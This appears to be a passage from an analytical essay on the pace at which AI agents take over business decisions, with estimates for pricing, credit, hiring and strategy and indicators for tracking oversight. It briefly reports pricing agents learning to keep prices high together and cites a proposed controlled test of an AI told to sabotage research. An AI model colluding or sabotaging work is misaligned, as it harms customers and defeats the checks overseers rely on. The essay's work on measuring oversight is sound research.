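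In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, and that this progress may not carry over to other expert work, where AI might need data that are hard to collect. Tadepalli also suspects that increased computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration. The first objection seems especially relevant to management, where good records of which decisions worked are scarce.

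Even if the AI Futures Project's forecast of AI's abilities is right, AI could take over decisions much more slowly. On the Remote Labor Index of freelance projects, the log-odds of the best agent's success rose by about 3 in a year, three times as fast as hybrid corn spread in Iowa, but clients did not hand their projects over to AI nearly that fast. Suppose AI can do all white-collar work by the end of 2027 and by then makes 1 per cent of decisions of some kind. It would make half of those decisions in 2032 at a displacement rate of 1.0, in 2039 at 0.4 and in about 2074 at 0.1.

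### From 1 to 50 per cent of decisions

The table applies the displacement rates from plant data and historical cases to the delegated share, which is the fraction of decisions that AI makes without a person deciding the case.

| Displacement rate per year | Time from 1 to 50% of decisions | Evidence for the rate | What could move a role to the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 460 years | Growth of American plants with a 5% productivity edge | Existing firms adopt agents themselves, or many AI-run firms open |
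| 0.1 | 46 years | Minimills in steel bar, index funds | A large buyer or regulator accepts AI decisions, and results become easy to compare |
| 0.4 | 11 years | Automated mortgage underwriting, hybrid corn across the US | The same agent works everywhere without local changes, and firms can try it on a few cases |
| 1.0 | 5 years | Hybrid corn in Iowa | No historical case here was faster |

Of these cases, only underwriting involves the kind of decision that agents might take over, and people still decided the harder applications. The plant data measure how fast firms grow, so the 0.01 rate applies to a role that people lose only when AI-run firms take business from other firms. All the faster rates come from technologies that succeeded.

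The times also leave out the years before AI reaches 1 per cent and are based on the assumption that its share can eventually reach 100 per cent. At a rate of 0.4, AI would need 14 years instead of 11 to reach half if people always kept 40 per cent of the decisions. It would never reach half if people always kept more than half.

AI that is better than experts at everything could spread faster than any of these technologies. AT&T needed decades to reorganise its business around mechanical switching. A capable enough agent could plan much of such a reorganisation itself, though people would still have to agree to it.

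### Pricing and credit

A supermarket chain with thousands of products can let an AI agent set prices in half its shops for a month and compare profits with the other half. Managers can reverse a bad price the same day, customers rarely know or care who set it, and no general law requires a person to set prices. Pricing therefore belongs between the 0.4 and 1.0 rows. At retailers that already change prices by software, AI's share of pricing decisions may already be above 1 per cent.

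The main legal risk in letting agents set prices is that they may learn to keep prices high together, as some did in the market experiments. Their owners could be liable if the agents form a cartel. Competition does little to enforce the ban on cartels, because every member of a successful cartel earns more. Enforcement therefore depends on regulators finding out.

Credit decisions are almost as frequent, but their results take longer to appear. Suppose 5 per cent of loans approved by people default, compared with 4 per cent of those approved by an agent. A lender would need about 6,700 loans of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. A large lender might make that many in a month, but would then have to wait a year or more for the defaults. The 0.4 row, with mortgage underwriting, seems about right for credit decisions.

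The law can slow the shift of decisions to AI. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation generally bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects, which a refusal of credit can have. It allows exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The ruling makes it harder for a lender to comply by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends.

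A rule requiring human review binds all lenders equally, but they can still compete to spend less on the review. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, spending ten minutes on an application adds $10 to its cost, while spending thirty seconds adds 50 cents. thezvi expects reviewers to learn that arguing with the AI slows everyone down and could get them replaced. Lenders can also lobby for weaker rules, or point to countries that have none. Competition is therefore more likely to turn the review into a formality than to end the legal requirement, unless regulators check how much time reviewers have and whether they can overrule the AI in practice.

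Some borrowers may prefer a person and be willing to pay for one. Competition does not eliminate such a preference, but progress in AI makes it more expensive. If a human decision costs $20, the borrower pays $5 extra for a person when an agent's decision costs $15, and $19 extra when it costs $1. In the games market, telling buyers who had designed a game made almost no difference to what they offered, so such preferences may do little to protect human decision-makers when people buy a product for its usefulness.

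### Hiring

Large employers can compare hiring methods in much the same way as lenders, but most firms hire too few people to do so. Suppose 80 per cent of the people managers hire stay for at least a year, compared with 84 per cent of those an agent hires. A firm would need about 1,440 hires by each method to have the same chance of detecting this difference. A call centre company might hire that many in one recruiting season. A firm that hires 200 people a year by each method would need about seven years, and by then the agent it was testing would be long out of date.

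AI could therefore spread through hiring for similar entry-level jobs at about 0.4 a year, and through hiring for specialist or senior jobs at closer to 0.1. Applicants' preferences might not slow the spread much, since most of those given a choice in the Philippine recruitment experiment picked the AI interviewer. A small firm could move to the faster row without running its own experiment if recruitment agencies published reliable results from thousands of employers.

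Liability is a stronger obstacle here. A prejudiced agent could turn away thousands of good applicants across many companies, compared with the dozens that a manager with the same prejudice might reject. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a rejected applicant's discrimination claim to proceed against Workday, whose software helps employers screen applicants. If courts hold suppliers responsible as well as employers, suppliers will have a reason to limit what their agents may decide.

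Whether liability keeps people involved depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. Suppose that each mistake costs the employer an average of $1,000 and that a reviewer catches 60 per cent of them, at a cost of $5 per application. If the agent makes a mistake in 2 per cent of cases, review saves an average of $12 per application, more than it costs. If better agents reduce the rate to 0.5 per cent, it saves only $3, less than it costs. Competition then pushes firms to drop the reviewer, even though the law on liability has not changed. If agents made fewer costly mistakes than people, liability would give firms a reason to prefer agents. Rare mistakes that affect thousands of applicants at once would be an exception, because a single lawsuit could cost more than years of savings.

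### Company strategy

A company might make two major strategic decisions a year, such as whether to buy a competitor or enter a new country. If people's decisions succeeded 50 per cent of the time and an agent's 55 per cent, the company would need about 1,560 decisions from each to detect the difference as reliably as in the other examples. If each made two decisions a year, that would take 780 years. Managers also disagree about what counts as success, and they may consider a decision a failure after two years but a success after ten.

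Competition does not speed up this feedback. Results from thousands of similar companies could help, but the ones that let agents choose their strategy would probably differ from the rest in other ways. The shortage of clear results may also make it hard to train AI for this work.

Cost savings give companies little reason to risk replacing top executives with AI agents. A company that spends $10 billion a year might pay its top executives $50 million, so replacing them all with agents that cost nothing would cut its costs by only 0.5 per cent. One bad acquisition could cost many times that. Firms may let agents set prices because agents are cheap, but to let them set strategy, firms would need to believe that agents make better decisions than executives.

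Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, explains why owners give managers discretion. An owner could order a purchasing manager to buy materials at a fixed price, but the manager would then miss a bargain if the market fell, or might buy from a supplier whose quality had become doubtful. No company has eliminated managers' discretion, because nobody can foresee everything that might happen. But owners need managers less when the right decision can be calculated. Fagan expects that companies could split off such activities and run them by detailed rules, and that owners might eventually let machines monitor the whole business.

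Unforeseen events are a good reason not to run a company by fixed rules, but a weaker reason not to use an AI agent, because an agent can read about a supplier's problems and change its plan. Agents might also take over strategy piece by piece. If they already choose prices, suppliers and staff, executives have fewer options left by the time a strategic question reaches them.

Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, requires every director to be a natural person, so a Delaware company cannot replace its board with an agent, however strong the competition. But its directors can approve plans that an agent has written, which could give the agent much of the real authority while the delegated share stayed at zero.

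Executives also control whether agents replace them, and few will volunteer. Competition from existing rivals would overcome this resistance very slowly, even if agents made companies 5 per cent more productive, so the role starts near the 0.01 row. Owners could move it to the 0.1 row or a faster one. An investment firm with 50 companies might put the same agent in charge of planning at all of them, and the founder of a new company might never hire an executive team.

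## Early indicators and how to read them

AI's market share is a poor early signal because its yearly gains start small, whereas the log-odds of the share rise steadily if the growth gap is constant. If AI systems made 2 per cent of a country's lending decisions last year and 3 per cent this year, a straight line through the two figures would reach half of all decisions in another 47 years. But the log-odds would have risen from −3.89 to −3.48, a displacement rate of 0.42 a year, and at that rate AI would make half of the decisions in about eight more years.

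Small errors in the readings can greatly change this forecast. If each reading could be wrong by half a point, the true share might have stayed at 2.5 per cent, or it might have risen from 1.5 to 3.5 per cent, in which case it would reach half of all decisions in less than four years. A sample of 1,000 decisions typically produces an error of about this size by chance. With 20,000 decisions in each year's sample, the forecast narrows to roughly six to twelve years. Further readings also help distinguish a constant displacement rate from a steady yearly gain. At a constant rate of 0.42, the third reading would be 4.5 per cent and the fifth almost 10 per cent, whereas a gain of one point a year would give 4 and 6 per cent.

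Changing a survey question can mislead even more than a small sample. About 9 per cent of American firms used AI in mid-2025, according to a note from the Federal Reserve (2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the figure at about 18 per cent by the end of the year. The log-odds rose by 0.8 in six months, faster than for hybrid corn in Iowa. But in November the Census Bureau changed its question from whether firms used AI to produce goods or services to whether they used it in any business function. AI use was already growing quickly under the old wording, so part of the increase was probably real, but we can't tell how much from these two figures.

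### Telling adoption from selection

Suppose firms A and B each decide half of the insurance claims in a market. Agents decide 10 per cent of A's claims and 50 per cent of B's, so the delegated share for the whole market is 30 per cent. A year later it is 38 per cent. The table shows three ways this could have happened.

| | B's share of claims | Delegated at A | Delegated at B | Within component | Between component |
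|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50% | 10% | 50% | | |
| Both firms delegate more | 50% | 18% | 58% | 8 points | 0 |
| Customers move to B | 70% | 10% | 50% | 0 | 8 points |
| Some of each | 60% | 14% | 54% | 4 points | 4 points |

The last two columns use the same decomposition as the productivity studies, with each firm's delegated share in place of its productivity. If both firms delegate more, a regulator who watches only market shares will see no change. A shift of customers to B won't show up in a survey of how much each firm delegates, because neither firm's answer will change.

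New firms need a separate term, equal to the newcomer's market share times the difference between its delegated share and the market's earlier average. Suppose an AI-run newcomer takes a tenth of the market, half from A and half from B, and its agents decide every claim. The market's delegated share then rises from 30 to 37 per cent, although A and B each delegate the same share of their claims as before.

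### Signs that roles are shrinking within firms

| Indicator | Definition | Data source | Warning | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated share by type of decision | Fraction of decisions that AI makes without a person deciding the case, by number and by value | Firms' own records; no regular public series | Log-odds rise by 0.4 a year or more over three readings | New decisions that nobody made before; a changed definition |
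| Override rate and review time | Fraction of AI proposals that reviewers change; minutes spent per case | Firms' own records; public code repositories for some software | Both fall, and reviewers miss more planted mistakes | Better AI, easier cases, clearer summaries |
| Hiring into junior decision roles | Number of new junior underwriters, buyers, credit analysts and similar staff | Payroll records, but no regular series for these roles | Hiring falls for two years while the volume of decisions grows | Recession, high interest rates, work moving abroad |
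| Cost of switching back | Time and money people would need to take over again at the same volume and quality | Missing; firms could run drills | Taking over would take longer than the firm could manage without its agents | Growing volume, ordinary staff turnover |

Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends unsupervised. A simple count of decisions can mislead, because agents also make decisions that nobody made before. Suppose a shop's staff set 1,000 prices a week and an agent starts adjusting each of them every hour. The agent makes 168,000 decisions a week, and the delegated share jumps from zero to 99 per cent, but the staff still set their 1,000 prices. It therefore helps to track the number of decisions people make as well as the share they delegate.

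*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) includes a survey question about the fraction of recurring decisions that AI recommends or fully automates. Its lowest band above zero covers everything up to 10 per cent, which is too wide for an early warning. At a displacement rate of 0.4, a firm would take six years to go from 1 to 10 per cent and would give the same answer throughout. The bands also combine the share of decisions involving AI with the amount of human control. A firm where AI recommends 80 per cent of decisions and a person approves each one doesn't fit any of them.

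That firm's delegated share is zero, even if nobody ever disagrees with the AI. To find out who really decides, firms could adapt a questionnaire that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes for major decisions at AI companies, such as whether to start training a new model. The questionnaire, meant to be filled in when someone signs off the decision, asks whether AI proposed the first options, supplied the analysis, or made recommendations that people adopted without much change. The answers could show that real authority has shifted even though the formal process hasn't changed, but they are subjective, and staff may play down the AI's part to protect their reputations.

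A firm could also run an experiment in which it randomly chooses which of two equally suitable suppliers the agent recommends. If managers ignored the recommendation, they would pick the recommended supplier half the time. If managers instead pick it 95 per cent of the time, the recommendation determines about 90 per cent of their choices. The experiment would not measure the agent's influence over which suppliers reached the shortlist.

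Chan and colleagues also recommend keeping lists of what AI systems may do with and without human approval. Such a list could give an earlier warning than the delegated share, because a firm normally gives an agent permission before it makes many decisions. But an unused permission has no effect, and staff may let agents do things the list forbids.

#### Misleading override rates

A falling override rate can mean that the AI has improved or that its reviewers are paying less attention. Suppose an agent is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of its mistakes without changing any correct proposals. They override 6 per cent of proposals, which leaves a final error rate of 4 per cent. If a better agent is wrong half as often, the override rate falls to 3 per cent and the final error rate to 2 per cent. If the agent stays the same but tired reviewers catch only 30 per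 cent of its mistakes, the override rate also falls to 3 per cent, but the final error rate rises to 7 per cent.

Review time helps somewhat to tell these apart, because a reviewer who spends ten seconds on a loan file can't have read it. But reviewers may also be faster because the agent writes better summaries. Planting known mistakes among the cases is more informative. Out of 100 planted mistakes, the attentive reviewers in this example would catch about 60 and the tired ones about 30. Chan and colleagues suggest a related test in which AI companies would instruct an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting and measure how often their checks catch it.

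Even attentive reviewers may defer too much to the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 aviation study by Skitka and co-authors, in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when they had automation. In a later study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. To measure this effect, a firm could have reviewers decide a random sample of cases before seeing the agent's proposals. If they disagree with the agent in 12 per cent of those cases but override only 3 per cent of the proposals they see first, the proposals are changing many of their decisions, though some of those changes may be improvements.

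The override rate can rise as people lose influence. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 cases a week and override 1 per cent of the 800 routine ones and 10 per cent of the 200 difficult ones. The overall rate is 2.8 per cent. If the firm stops sending them routine cases, the rate rises to 10 per cent, although they now see only a fifth of the cases and make 20 changes a week instead of 28. Dividing overrides by all cases, including those nobody reviewed, gives a rate that falls from 2.8 to 2 per cent.

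Counting the mistakes that reach customers would show whether review works, but only after the damage is done. Chan and colleagues propose recording defects in AI-written work by how much human review it received. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that such records are lagging indicators. They can also mislead. If firms send the riskiest work to reviewers, reviewed work could have more defects than unreviewed work even though review helps. Choosing at random which cases people review would prevent this problem.

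A firm can tell early whether review is becoming impossible by comparing the time it would take with the time people have. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents wrote. If the agents' output doubled, reading it would take the whole week. Hochstein (2026) explains in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the estimate is based on the average amount of text per session, so it does not show how much people read. Much of the text may not need reading.

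*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a study in which agents at Anthropic spent 80 per cent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. A fall in this figure could mean that people were answering faster or that agents had stopped asking, so it would need checking against the permission lists.

#### Junior hiring and the way back

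Hiring changes sooner than employment, just as horse breeding declined before the number of working horses did. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the junior share of technical hires at Anthropic fell from 27 to 9 per cent, while the junior share of all technical staff fell only from 21 to 14 per cent. The junior share of hires can fall even if a firm hires as many juniors as before. For example, it would fall from 27 to 9 per cent if a firm hired 27 juniors and 73 experienced people one year, then 27 juniors and 273 experienced people the next. But at Anthropic, the number of open junior positions also fell sharply. These were technical jobs at an AI company, though, and few junior engineers have decision-making roles.

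The difficulty of switching back to human workers shows whether a firm could still reverse its decision to delegate. Suppose an insurer uses AI agents to decide 10,000 claims a week and still employs five people who can each decide 100. If it stopped using the agents, those five could decide 5 per cent of the claims, and the rest would have to wait while the insurer recruited and trained another 95 people. If training takes six months and the insurer can survive only two weeks of delays, it can no longer do without its agents.

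Counting qualified staff may overstate what they can do, because skills fade without practice. A drill in which staff decide a random sample of claims without AI would show how fast and accurate they still are. Training may also get worse before anyone leaves. In an internal Anthropic study, some engineers had fewer chances to mentor colleagues because those colleagues took their questions to Claude first.

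### Signs that firms are losing share

| Indicator | Definition | Data source | Warning | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth gap | Yearly sales growth of AI-heavy firms minus that of similar firms, in log points | Business surveys linked to sales records; no regular series | A gap of 10 points or more that opens after adoption and lasts | Successful firms adopt AI first; mergers |
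| Responsiveness | Extra growth per unit of extra productivity | Census records for manufacturing, years late; weaker data elsewhere | A lasting rise after decades of decline | Changes in regulation or the cost of hiring |
| AI-run firms' share of entry | Fraction of new firms, and of their sales, where agents make most operating decisions | Missing; business registers do not record it | A share several times that among existing firms | Many tiny firms that never grow |
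| Price gap | Difference in price between AI-run and people-run firms for the same quality | Some online marketplaces; no official series | The gap widens and customers move to the cheaper firms | Lower quality, temporary discounts |

The growth gap is the most direct of these indicators, because it equals the displacement rate at any moment, but measuring it takes many firms. If yearly sales growth has a standard deviation of 29 points, as among the American firms described earlier, a researcher would need about 530 firms of each type to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point gap in one year. To have the same chance of detecting a 1.1-point gap, the researcher would need almost 11,000 of each type, so only a large official survey could do it in one year. The researcher would also need growth figures from before adoption, to check that the AI-heavy firms were not already growing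 faster.

Responsiveness indicates how quickly any future productivity advantage would turn into growth. People often look instead at job reallocation, the number of jobs that businesses create and destroy as a share of employment. Decker and colleagues explain that reallocation can rise either because productivity differences widen or because businesses respond more strongly to them. Suppose plants one standard deviation above the average are 40 log points more productive and responsiveness is 0.2, so they grow 8 points faster. AI could raise this growth difference to 12 points by increasing their advantage to 60 log points or by increasing responsiveness to 0.3. In the first case, growth might return to normal once other plants catch up. In the second, every later advantage would also have a larger effect.

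Responsiveness, or how strongly a firm's growth depends on its productivity, is a slow indicator. The plant records in a 2018 study of it ended in 2010. Outside manufacturing, it is also measured using output per worker, which is misleading for firms that replace staff with agents.

AI-run firms' share of new firms changes earlier than their share of all firms, but extrapolating from log-odds can greatly exaggerate what it implies. Suppose AI-run firms are 1 per cent of all firms and 20 per cent of new ones, a tenth of all firms are new each year, and both kinds are equally likely to close. After one year, 2.9 per cent of all firms are AI-run, and the log-odds of that share have risen by 1.1. At that rate, AI-run firms would make up half of the market in just over three more years. But their share of all firms cannot exceed 20 per cent unless they survive longer than other firms or their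 share of new firms grows.

Price gaps can be a misleading indicator of a productivity advantage. One AI-run firm may have lower costs but match its rivals' prices and keep the savings as profit, while another with no cost advantage may charge less because investors are paying for its expansion. Profit margins help tell the two apart.

### What existing trackers cover

Official business surveys are the most representative source, but they mainly measure adoption. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of firms used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026. The survey behind it comes out every two weeks and also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months.

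Firms' expectations have become a better guide to their later use of AI. The news site TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study that compared the two. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 per cent in six months, but it grew by 14 per cent. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20 per cent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were using it by the second quarter of 2026.

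Measured adoption depends on whether a survey counts firms or individuals. The Census Bureau's figures give a firm with five employees the same weight as one with 50,000. Allen cites a separate survey of individuals in which about 41 per cent used generative AI for work in late 2025, though some of them may have done so when their employer had not adopted it.

None of these figures is a delegated share. Bonney and colleagues found that 66 per cent of the firms using AI did so only to help workers with tasks, and that only 2 per cent of firms reported a fall in employment because of AI. A firm that hired fewer people because of AI may still answer that AI has not reduced its employment. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. These companies all use Anthropic's model, Claude, so they may not be typical.

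AI companies' usage reports have more detail about what people delegate. In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) rated Claude's freedom to make choices on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, its programming agent, than in its chat and office products. About a third of the difference came from a different mix of tasks, and the rest from people delegating more of the same kinds of task. For example, the median session that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and office products, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. Freedom to choose an article's wording is different from authority over a firm's money or staff.

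The totals in these reports also depend on which products they cover. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77 per cent of business use through its programming interface as automation, compared with about 50 per cent of use on its chat site. If the interface's share of all use rose from 20 to 40 per cent, overall automation would rise from about 55 to 61 per cent, even if the rate for each product stayed the same.

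Anthropic also publishes a measure of how much of each occupation's work people already do with Claude. It gives full weight to automated tasks and half weight to tasks where Claude assists a person. An occupation could therefore score 50 per cent even if people made every decision.

Usage reports provide little information about managers in particular. Managers made up 23 per cent of the roughly 9,700 respondents to the survey accompanying the June report, but management tasks accounted for only 4 per cent of sessions. The data come from one supplier's users and are updated infrequently for a technology that changes so fast. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard still listed June 26 as its last update.

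A few AI companies have begun to measure delegation and oversight in their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators check the figures. These measurements come closest to tracking the delegated share and the quality of review, but they cover a single, unusual industry. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Anthropic has not said what reading would make it limit automation. Without a threshold set in advance, managers can explain away each new reading.

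Payroll trackers such as ADP's are the best source on junior hiring, but they don't show which firms use AI or who makes decisions. Researchers could use the same records to follow junior underwriters, buyers and credit analysts separately, though some of these groups may be too small for reliable monthly figures.

The largest gap in the data is the delegated share, meaning the share of decisions that software makes without a person. An official survey could start to fill it by asking firms about one narrow decision, such as how many of their last 100 customer refunds were approved by software alone. Answers from 200 firms would cover 20,000 refunds, but they would be much less precise than 20,000 independent cases, because a firm that automates one refund probably automates most of them. The survey would need thousands of firms to distinguish a delegated share of 2 per cent from one of 3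 per cent.
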